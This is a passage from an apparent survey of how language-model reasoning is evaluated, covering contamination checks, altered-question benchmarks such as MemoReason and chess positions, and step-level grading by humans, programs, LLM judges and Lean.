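The second mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from the reasoning trace, deleted the statement that gave the answer, and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model then answered correctly with reasoning off. When they used meaningless text of similar length instead, it wrongly named the seventh king.

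The same pattern held in both of the study's question sets, where related facts helped more than filler of similar length. The Nepal example shows why a correct answer to a recall question can depend on what the model writes first. It is not the purest case of priming, though, because a model with the first nine kings already in its context only has to continue the list.

Priming can also mislead. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces whose checkable facts were all true led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing a false one. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question, and the gap narrowed but did not disappear. Keeping only traces with true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But a search-enabled model checked those facts, so the higher figure doesn't measure recall without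 sources.

A recall score therefore needs to be reported with the reasoning setting used. The test shows which facts a model can produce at once when reasoning is off, and which it can reach with more work when reasoning is on. Reasoning can also help a model recall facts, which makes the two harder to test separately. Suppose a model can't state the formula n(n + 1)/2 when asked directly, but later finds the sum of the numbers from 1 to 137. The first few lines of working may have helped it recall the formula, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model worked out the answer without the formula.

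## Changing the questions so that memory stops helping

A model that remembers the answer should pass a recall test, but remembering the answer spoils a reasoning test. To guard against this, evaluators can look for signs that the model saw the test during training, or change the questions so that a remembered answer is no longer correct.

### Looking for copies of the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a copy of the test in the training data. A developer can split each question into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and search the training text for them. Outsiders seldom have that text, so they search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, nine from each of its 57 subjects. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the search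 results along with the exact text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

A web page that contains a question may not be in a model's training data, and even if it is, the model may have learned little from it. The search can also miss copies. A 20-word question contains 13 runs of eight words, and changing only the 8th and 16th words alters all of them. The search could therefore miss a blog post that discusses the question in slightly different words and reveals the answer.

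### Asking for a hidden option

Evaluators can also look for contamination in a model's replies. In a masked-option test, the tester hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, tells the model which option is correct and asks it to write the missing one. Knowing the subject should not be enough to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong answer. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with six models on the same MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for DeepSeek-R1 to 21.4% for Qwen3-235B.

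Some of these may have been good guesses. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, the hidden one could well be 30. Reddy M and Karmakar ignore such cases when they put the chance of an exact match without memory at about zero. A fairer comparison would use newly written questions that no model has seen.

They also counted a question as contaminated if the model wrote at least half the words of the hidden option, or filled in a single word missing from the question. This raised the average to 72.5%, which is probably much too high, because a fluent reader can often supply a missing word. A model's failure to fill in the option doesn't prove that the test is uncontaminated. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, which suggests that the software misread its replies.

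Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, test for memorization by asking a model to predict the next token of a passage twice, first with nothing added and then after similar passages from the same dataset. Similar text should help with a new passage, but it tends to interfere with one the model has memorized. For a patent text in a small model's training data, the added passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. For a patent text from 2025, which the model could not have seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

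On 11 open models with known training data, this method gave higher contamination scores to datasets the model had trained on than to unseen ones about 95% of the time. It failed on leading commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually replied to the passage instead of continuing it. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, scores did not clearly differ between datasets they had probably seen and datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues think strong models predict familiar text so well that the added passages change too few predictions to measure.

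### Comparing questions by date

A model cannot have memorized a question written after its training data ended. If it does worse on questions from after this cutoff, memory may have helped with the earlier ones. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) made this comparison with 482 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, using LLM judges to score the models' answers from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones, while GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some of the models' answers were nearly identical to the accepted answers on the site.

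The copied answers are good evidence of memorization, but the comparison by date can't show how much of the drop memorization explains. Later questions may be harder or concern newer versions of the software, so a programmer who had read nothing since the cutoff might also do worse on them.

Results from AIME, the mathematics contest, show how hard it is to tell whether a model does worse on new problems because they are harder or because it can't rely on memory. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that a model with a July 2024 cutoff solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025. It finished its reasoning on only 11 of the 30 new problems and got all 11 right, whereas it finished 62.0% of the old problems and got 90.3% of those right. The lower score therefore came from unfinished reasoning,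 which suggests that the new problems were harder, although remembering a similar solution could also help a model finish.

The paper finds some sign of memory in the problems on which the model never finished reasoning. The model answered 6.6% of the old ones correctly, but none of the 19 from 2025. This is weak evidence, because a model with a 6.6% success rate would get all 19 wrong about 27% of the time.

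Other comparisons by date found no consistent drop on newer questions. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions with sources from after their training cutoff as on older ones, though GPT-5.4 had only three such newer questions. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks AI agents to rediscover scientific findings, found no consistent advantage for older tasks of the same difficulty.

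The cutoff should matter most when the answer is a fact that the model could have stored. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions, including some about events that had happened by the cutoff. A model trained on news from that period can report the outcome instead of predicting it. The models did better on those questions, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet.

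### New numbers and new names

If evaluators alter the questions, they don't need to know what is in the training data. For example, a question might ask how many pencils a teacher has left after buying three boxes of twelve and giving away eight. The answer is 28. If the teacher instead buys seven boxes of fifteen and gives away 23, the method is the same but the answer is 82, so a model that has only memorized "28" will get it wrong.

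GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark paper, made this approach well known. It turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates and produced 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. It tested 25 models, found lower scores on the new versions and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

Later work weakened that conclusion. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of the models, accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not independent. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant drop. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they accounted for this too, the drop was no longer significant for 4 of the 8.

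The remaining drops had different causes. The small model phi-2 did worse on the new versions when it had to do the arithmetic itself, but not when it could write code to do it. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small one. The re-evaluation also covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) later used the same 100 problems to test other alterations. Changes in wording and format mostly had little effect on the stronger models, and irrelevant information made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini.

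Changing the numbers in a question stops a model from reusing a remembered answer, but the model can still apply a remembered method, such as using the formula for the sum of the first n integers to add the numbers from 1 to 137. A model that has practised on thousands of similar problems, like the model Nwadike and colleagues imagine, therefore keeps its advantage.

A tester can change the rules so that a learned method gives the wrong answer. For example, if the question is 46 + 35 in base eight, the correct answer is 103, but a model that adds in base ten as usual will answer 81.

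### MemoReason

A page of text is harder to change than a short arithmetic problem, because its names, dates and numbers depend on one another. In *MemoReason* (September 2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues changed the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as Toyota and the Apollo program. They made each introduction into a template by marking its names, numbers and dates, then used the template to generate ten fictitious versions.

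One fictitious passage mentions the liberation of Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of the Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. The model has to say how many years passed between the two events (11). Written rules keep the passages coherent. For example, if a passage reports fourteen casualties, nine of them injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must also stay in order, and people must have plausible lifespans.

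Each passage has 12 questions, which makes 1,200 factual questions and 12,000 fictitious ones. There are four types of question, which require finding a stated fact, doing arithmetic, working with dates or making another kind of inference. For each type, one question has an answer that changes with the details, one has an answer that stays the same, and one can't be answered from the passage. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to answer without an explanation.

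The researchers compare each question with its own fictitious versions. For question i, the paired difference is

Δᵢ = Fᵢ − Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is 1 if the model answers the factual question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and Fᵢ is the share of the ten fictitious versions that it answers correctly. If a model gets the factual question right and 8 of the 10 fictitious ones right, the difference is −0.2. If it gets the factual question wrong and 3 of the 10 right, the difference is +0.3. The average over all questions is the model's change in accuracy. An earlier benchmark had used different questions for its real and invented passages, so a lower score on the invented ones could have meant that those questions were harder.

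The table shows the results for the nine models. The last column covers only reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Factual | Fictitious | Error rate multiplied by | Change on reasoning questions with new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 1.78 | −7.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 1.53 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 1.36 | −6.6 |
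| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 1.34 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 1.25 | −6.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.11 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.06 | −6.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 1.28 | −8.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 1.09 | −7.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.37 points overall, but its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%. All nine models scored significantly lower on the reasoning questions with new answers, while only three did on reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same.

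A model reciting from memory would often give the real-world answer to a fictitious question, but only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to the reasoning questions matched the real-world answer. The invented names might have kept the models from recalling the real facts, so the researchers also tested four models on passages that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%.

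The drop therefore shows that familiar content helps, but not that the models recited answers. The low rate of real-world answers doesn't rule out recitation either, because it concerns only the fictitious questions. A model could recall an answer about Toyota, then work from the passage when the company is invented and sometimes make a mistake. It would do worse on the fictitious questions without ever giving a real-world answer to one. A model that reasons in both cases could get similar results if it tracks familiar names more accurately.

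Memory may help with more than reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped 7.8 points when it only had to find a stated fact that had changed, almost as much as on the reasoning questions. Claude's score dropped 3.1 points on such questions, which was not significant. Some of the models may simply read unfamiliar passages less accurately.

If familiarity comes from repeated exposure, the drop should be larger for passages whose names appear more often in the training data. A check using name counts from OLMo 3 7B Think's training data found no clear relationship. However, all 100 passages are about famous subjects, and a comparison with obscure ones might have turned out differently.

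### Mixed passages and longer reasoning

The researchers also replaced between 10% and 90% of the details. Claude's accuracy fell to 91.88% with 80% replaced, slightly below its 92.30% on fully fictitious passages. Six of the seven models tested this way did worst with 50% or 80% replaced, and scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher when everything was fictitious.

A likely reason is that a mixed passage can contradict what the model knows. If a passage about Toyota keeps the company's name but changes its founding date, the model's stored knowledge conflicts with the text. A fully fictitious passage avoids this conflict because the model has no stored facts about the company. The recoveries are small, though, and may be due to chance.

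More reasoning did not remove the advantage of familiar content. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B at three effort settings:

| Effort | Factual | Fictitious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 points |
| Medium | 94.25% | 89.90% | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67% | 88.31% | 4.36 |

Medium effort gave the best scores on both kinds of passage. The gap in scores between the two kinds was significant at all three effort settings, but the gaps did not differ significantly from each other, so the apparent widening may be due to chance.

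OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes out its reasoning, beat the Instruct version, which doesn't, by 15.0 points on the factual reasoning questions and 12.6 points on the fictitious ones. So most of the benefit of reasoning remained when the model could not have remembered the passages.

### Chess positions with no precedent

MemoReason has only familiar and invented passages, with mixtures of the two. Chess offers finer grades of novelty, because databases record how often each position has occurred. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, a study first released in January and since extended, used three sets of 500 positions:

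- Common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players.
- Near positions came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend a move. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025, then Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. They ran all five with little or no reasoning and also tested GPT-5 at moderate effort. The table shows how often each model proposed an illegal move.

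| Model | Common | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

(Every model wrote its move in two notations. The GPT figures come from one and the others from the other, so small differences between them mean little.)

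The models' moves also got worse as the positions became less familiar. But Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, because good moves may be harder to find in strange positions, while the rules are the same in every position. They conclude that the models do not reliably apply the rules of chess in unfamiliar positions.

The random positions are less familiar than the common ones, but they also put the player to move in check far more often (54% of positions, compared with 0.4%). A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, which rules out many otherwise legal moves. Positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random set, depending on the model. Familiarity still seems to matter, because even without those positions, illegal moves were more common in the random set than in the near set. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 32.7%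 to 51.7%.

Claude's figure also depends on the protocol. The researchers limited its replies to 1,024 tokens, and it reached the limit on 200 of the 500 random positions because it started reasoning before giving the required output. Most of these replies contained no move and counted as illegal. On the other 300 positions, the rate was 54.3%.

Pleiss and colleagues also argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. Each 1,000 tokens of reasoning improved GPT-5's moves by 22.5% in common positions but only 3.8% in random ones. However, harder problems usually need more work, and GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on the random positions. Reasoning also cut its rate of illegal moves in random positions from 65.0% to 12.4%. GPT-5 had probably never seen any of these positions before, yet when it wasn't in check it made illegal moves in only 0.9% of them, which looks more like applying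 the rules than remembering games.

A newer result from linguistics also suggests that leading models can handle unfamiliar problems. The International Linguistics Olympiad gives secondary-school students a few examples from a language they have probably never seen, and asks them to work out its rules and use them, for example to translate new sentences. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the unpublished problems from the 2026 contest, and members of the official jury graded a selection of the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored at gold-medal level. Prior knowledge of the languages did not significantly help the models. The models may well have seen problems from earlier olympiads, but human contestants practise on those too.

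### Harder, unnatural or faulty questions

Changing a question can make it harder for reasons unrelated to whether a model has memorized it. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions to describe the main subject instead of naming it. The six models' average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, which the researchers attribute to reliance on familiar wording. But a model asked about "the physicist who proposed general relativity" must identify Einstein before it can answer, so the new version also tests that fact. GPT-4o was the only model that did not lose accuracy, possibly because it had rewritten the questions.

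One way to check whether altered questions are also harder is to give them to a solver that cannot have memorized the originals. The chess study included Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without human games. Its average loss per move ranged from 0.04 to 0.54 of a pawn across the three sets, so part of the language models' decline in move quality probably reflects difficulty. Leela made no illegal moves in any of the sets.

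An unnatural question may also test an ability that nobody needs. Chess players never see boards with pieces scattered at random, so a model could fail on these boards and still play well in any real game. The failure would matter little to someone who wants a chess partner, but more to a researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned the rules or only the positions in which people usually apply them.

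Faulty questions are harder to detect, because an answer key can be right for the original question and wrong for its altered versions. Suppose a question requires adding two numbers, but the template computes the answer by multiplying them. If both numbers in the original are 2, the answer is 4 either way. If an altered version uses 3 and 5, the key gives 15, and a model that correctly answers 8 is marked wrong.

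Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and answers for MemoReason, and human reviewers had to correct almost half of them. A later audit found another 15 faulty questions, which the researchers fixed before releasing the benchmark. If 5% of the answer keys still had such faults, a strong model would appear to lose nearly 5 points on questions with new answers. Strong and weak models would also show similar drops, as they did. But faulty keys can't explain all of the drop, because OLMo 3 7B Instruct still lost 3.8 points when the researchers changed only the names in questions whose answers stayed the same.

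People also do better with familiar content. Experienced chess players recognize common groups of pieces, and a random board takes that help away. So a drop on altered questions doesn't prove that a model can't reason, unless a similar drop would prove the same about people. Pleiss and colleagues expect that people would slow down on random boards but still follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which players identified checks with an error rate below 1% even in an unfamiliar notation. But they did not test people on the positions they gave the models, and a fair comparison would require people to work from the same line of text without drawing the board.

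Accuracy on the altered questions is often more informative than the drop from the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points on MemoReason's reasoning questions with new answers, but it still got about 89% of the fictitious versions right. It could not have memorized those answers, because the researchers had invented the facts behind them. It could still have used a learned routine, such as subtracting the earlier date from the later one whenever a question asks how many years passed. For Velanthor, that routine gives 11, the same answer a model would reach by working out what the question means.

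## Checking the steps of a model's reasoning

A learned routine and careful reasoning can lead to the same answer through different steps. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and sells 6 pens. It has 30 left, because 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30. Suppose a model writes that 3 × 12 = 38 and 38 − 6 = 30. Both equations are false, but the second error cancels the first, so its answer still counts as correct under exact-match scoring.

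Cases like this support the main argument of Nwadike and colleagues that accurate answers are not enough to establish how a model reasoned. A model can answer correctly because it calculated properly, remembered the answer, took a shortcut that works only on this kind of question, or made two errors that cancel. A total score combines all these cases, so it gives developers little help in finding out why the model fails elsewhere.

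They want evaluators to grade the steps as well. A trace is valid, in their terms, if each step is correct by the rules of its subject and the steps agree with each other and with the conclusion. Suppose a trace has T steps, and vₜ is 1 if step t passes a check and 0 if it fails. The evaluator can then calculate two scores:

- Step validity is (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T) / T, the share of steps that pass.
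- The verified-solution score is v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T, which is 1 only if every step passes.

The evaluator averages each score over all the traces. A ten-step trace with one false step gets 0.9 for step validity but 0 as a verified solution. The pens trace gets 0 for both.

Nwadike and colleagues would describe a benchmark that doesn't let evaluators check a model's reasoning steps as a test of task performance rather than strong evidence of reasoning. Publishing the reasoning traces without testing them adds little, since a trace can read well and still be wrong. When evaluators do test the traces, the value of the results depends largely on how they decide whether a step passes.

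### Marking by people

For several years, researchers have paid people to mark the steps in models' reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment from 2022, in which Uesato and colleagues had people label errors in GSM8K solutions. Models trained only on final answers got about as many questions wrong as models trained with feedback on each step, but they reached more of their right answers through wrong steps. In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution automatically.

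To score a trace or give a verdict on it, a human marker needs the problem, a rubric and usually a reference solution. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a 10-point rubric. A trace earns up to 7 points for covering the essential steps and 3 for the right answer. Markers then deduct up to one point each for repetition, an early error and a lack of rigour. The faulty trace for the pens problem gets neither of the two essential steps right, so it earns 0 points for steps and 3 for the answer. It then loses a full point because the error comes in the first step, which leaves 2 out of 10.

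*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter, yes-or-no judgement. Mathematics graduate students called a solution sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps. They looked for guesses, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and other fallacies. Three different markers reviewed each solution in turn.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked physicists only for the number of the first false step, or a blank if no step was false. Markers therefore all look for the same thing, and they avoid the difficult question of which error caused a wrong answer. For the pens trace, the result is step 1. The method ignores everything after the first false step, so a trace with one early slip gets the same label as one that is nonsense from that point on. It also counts an error that the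 model corrects a line later.

Even this simpler task is hard to do consistently. In a pilot with six markers, pairs of markers agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time. Markers disagreed mostly about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and then abandons it. Yeadon and colleagues decided that abandoning an approach is not an error, but making a false claim while exploring it is. Expert marking is also expensive, and the physicists labeled only 174 of the study's 237 traces.

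### Matching a reference solution

A program that writes a problem can also write its solution, and an evaluator can compare the model's working with that solution. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, since revised to cover models from 2026) presents an engineering benchmark built this way. Each of its 150 templates picks realistic numbers and produces a question with a full derivation.

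In one template, a mass is attached to two springs, and the model must calculate how fast it vibrates. If the springs are in parallel, with stiffnesses of 3,000 and 5,000 newtons per metre, the combined stiffness is 8,000 newtons per metre. For a mass of 20 kilograms, the natural frequency is √(8,000/20), or 20 radians per second. The combined stiffness and the natural frequency are milestones. The evaluator calculates the share of milestones that appear in the model's response.

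In the pens problem, the milestones would be 36 and 30. The faulty trace contains only the second, so its coverage is 50%. Another model might treat 6 pens as half a box and calculate 2.5 × 12 = 30. This reasoning is correct, but its coverage is also 50% because it omits 36. Gull and colleagues send unmatched milestones to an LLM judge, which can recognize a value in another form. They give no credit for a milestone that the judge labels unnecessary, so a valid shortcut still loses marks. Coverage measures how closely a response follows one route, and it gives credit for a milestone's number even when the number appears in the wrong place.

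Zheng and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they gave each problem a "skeleton" of 2 to 10 essential steps and had Gemini 3 Pro judge reasoning traces against it. The judge agreed less with human graders when it had the skeleton (weighted kappa of 0.436) than when it had only the correct answer (0.608). Their explanation is that a judge without the skeleton more readily accepts valid solutions that take a different path.

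### Arithmetic and code checks

An arithmetic check redoes every calculation shown in a response and lists those done incorrectly. It would catch both errors in the pens trace, since 3 × 12 is 36 and 38 − 6 is 32. Its flags are usually right. A domain expert reviewed 189 of them for Gull and colleagues and found that 171 were real errors.

The check does not test whether the calculation was the right one to do. If a model adds the 6 pens instead of subtracting them and writes 36 + 6 = 42, the step passes because the arithmetic is correct. A solution can also state a false rule and still have every number right. For example, a model might write that stiffnesses add when springs are in series, which is false, and then correctly add them for the parallel springs in the question. Gull and colleagues inserted 60 misstated rules like this into otherwise correct solutions, and their arithmetic and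 matching checks detected none of them.

A program can check more if it has a full list of how the quantities in a problem depend on one another. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated problems in the style of school mathematics. In one problem, the solver must find the total number of organs in a salt marsh from a description of the marsh, its manatees and each manatee's organs. The program has the full list of dependencies, so it can check whether each step uses the right quantities. It rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one.

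This program doesn't check which operation a step performs, so a model could add two numbers that it should have multiplied and still pass. On the longest problems, 109 wrong answers came with traces that passed every check. The method also requires a computer-generated problem and a trace in a fixed format, so it won't work on the ordinary prose that most models write.

### Language models as markers

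A language model can check reasoning written in ordinary prose. It receives the question, the reasoning trace and often the correct answer, then judges each step or gives the number of the first false one. Nwadike and colleagues treat these judgments as weaker evidence than a mechanical check. LLM judges have general faults, and one that has the correct answer may also compare answers and neglect the steps.

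Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight models as markers. The 237 traces were solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Each marker's score was the average of the share of flawed traces it flagged and the share of sound traces it passed, so guessing would score 50%. The markers averaged 63.7% when they weren't shown the correct answer and 79.6% when they were.

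This large improvement came mostly from the markers getting better at spotting wrong answers, rather than at checking steps. On traces with a wrong answer, they caught 29.9 percentage points more of the errors. On traces with a right answer but a false step, they caught 8.3 points fewer, though that change may be due to chance. A program that read no steps and flagged every wrong answer would have scored 88.8%, because it would have flagged 83 of the 107 flawed traces and passed all 130 sound ones.

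The researchers then gave seven of the markers traces with wrong answers and told them the answers were correct. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the markers were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a marker had earlier found the exact first error without help, but in 98 of those cases it passed the trace after being told the answer was correct.

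Conversely, when the researchers paired a sound trace with a wrong reference answer, flags rose by 58.0 points, and 82.9% of the new flags were for a step in the middle of the trace. The markers had invented errors to explain the mismatch. Mistakes in benchmarks can cause the same problem by accident. The researchers closely reviewed 99 physics questions and judged that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically defective. To test whether a marker can check reasoning, evaluators should therefore withhold the reference answer.

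Claude Fable 5 was the best marker under those conditions, flagging 72.6% of the flawed traces and passing 96.1% of the sound ones. It flagged 83.3% of traces with wrong answers when it was given no answer, but only 19.2% when it was told that the wrong answer was correct.

Asking a model to judge each step separately may help. Guo and colleagues found that this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's F1 score for spotting unsound solutions from 75.9% to 83.4%. The model could see the whole solution while it judged each step. When Yeadon and colleagues hid the later steps, the markers averaged 61.4%, slightly worse than with the whole trace. False alarms also add up across steps. If a marker wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 26% of sound ten-step traces.

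Language models, too, have trouble spotting misstated rules. Gull and colleagues planted 60 of them, and each of four LLM judges identified at most about a third as errors. The researchers also tested process reward models, a type of model for grading reasoning steps that PRM800K helped to establish. When the best of these flagged a step in reasoning that led to a correct answer, it was wrong three times out of four.

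### Formal proof checkers

Mathematicians can avoid these doubts by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Lean takes a statement and its proof, both written as code, and checks that every inference follows from its rules. It then accepts the proof or reports where it fails. It would accept a proof that 3 × 12 − 6 = 30 and reject one that relied on 3 × 12 = 38. If the proof uses no added assumptions and the checking software is sound, an accepted proof is valid, no matter how long it is or who wrote it.

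People must still confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates the pens problem as 3 × (12 − 6) = 18. The equation is true, so Lean will accept a proof of it, but it describes a shop that sells 6 pens from every box. Other mismatches are harder to see. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and 30 − 36 gives 0. A theorem about a shop that takes orders for more pens than it has could therefore pass the checker and mean something its author didn't intend. A reader has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and any extra assumptions, which usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

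Formal checking also covers only what someone can express formally. A checker can confirm that the frequency of 20 follows from the equations for two springs, but not that those equations describe the machine on the bench. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about everyday problems that depend on intuition or unstated constraints. And if a model writes informal notes before it produces a formal proof, the checker verifies only the proof, so the notes could still contain mistakes.

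### How often correct answers hide bad steps

Several researchers have used these methods to count the correct answers that came with bad working. Their results range from under 1% to about half:

| Study | Models and problems | What counted as bad working | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 14 models, 150 mathematics problems | A process score of 3 or less out of 10 | 6.6% (66 of 996) |
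| Yeadon and colleagues | 3 frontier models, 79 physics questions | Any false step | 15.6% (24 of 154) |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same | No valid argument for the answer | 1.3% (2 of 154) |
| Puduppully and colleagues | 1 small model, synthetic problems with 15, 20 and 23 operations | Any failure of the program's checks | 0.5%, 7.5% and 31.6% |
| Gull and colleagues | 11 models, 2,250 engineering problems | A displayed calculation that the arithmetic check flags | 0.6% to 23.2%, depending on the model |
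| Guo and colleagues | 2 models from early 2025, 146 competition problems | Any unsound or unjustified step | 50.4% (59 of 117) |

These figures don't estimate a single underlying rate, because the researchers used different rubrics, problems and models.

The rubric matters most in the physics study. Of its 237 traces, 24 reached a correct answer despite a false step, but only two of those lacked a valid argument. In eight others, the model repaired the error or made it in a line of thought that it later dropped. Seven contained a false side remark that the answer didn't need. In the remaining seven, the error could not affect the result. For example, one derivation included the same wrong factor twice, but the factor's square was 1, so the result was unchanged.

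In the remaining two traces, the model reached the right answer by luck. One question asked how a mute changes several properties of a violin, including whether the last one, a resonance frequency, goes up or down. The model argued that an amplitude would fall and answered "down". The frequency also falls, because the mute adds mass. These counts are small, and the lead author had to decide where the error was in 16 of the 24 traces.

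Counting repaired errors can change the result. Suppose a model writes that 3 × 12 = 38, then corrects the product to 36 and subtracts 6 to get 30. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the first step contains an error, and an arithmetic check would flag it too. But the trace covers every milestone, and a teacher would probably give it full marks. In the physics study, leaving out the eight repaired or abandoned errors lowers the rate from 15.6% to 10.4%. The choice probably matters more for models that reason at length, since they have more chances to make a mistake and fix it.

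Zheng and colleagues call their 66 low-scoring traces "lucky guesses", but their scoring formula can't show that the model guessed. The formula starts with 10 times the share of steps that the judge accepts, then subtracts up to 3 points if the trace is longer or shorter than the reference solution and up to 5 if the first error comes early. If the reference has five steps and a model writes eight, of which only the first is false, the trace starts with 8.75 points, loses 3 for length and 5 for the early error, and ends with 0.75. Yet the other seven steps could be a complete and correct solution. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human marks (0.64).

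Guo and colleagues report the highest rate partly because they count any unjustified conclusion as a failure. Competition problems often ask for a number that a solver can guess by trying small cases but that takes much more work to prove. A model that spots the pattern and states the right number without proving it would fail their test. The same model would pass under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, which counts a missing proof as an error only if the claim is false. The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning was widest on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where none of the models' 13 correct answers had sound reasoning behind it. Yeadon and colleagues, by contrast, used only exact-answer questions, to make guessing harder.

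Longer problems also give a model more chances to make bad steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained their model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, all with correct working. When they tested it on problems with 23 operations, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 58.0%, and the share of correct answers with invalid traces rose to 31.6%. A share measured on short, familiar problems may therefore not hold for longer ones.

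The 31.6% figure includes traces that may reflect broken formatting as much as bad reasoning, since the program could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers. Counting only traces that were well formed but used the wrong quantities or names lowers the share to 16.2%. The problems also use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 22, like hours on a clock. With only 23 possible values, a wrong quantity often has the right value by coincidence. In 234 of the traces, a wrong quantity either matched the right value this way or still led to the right result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. The model had only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying its rates to frontier systems.

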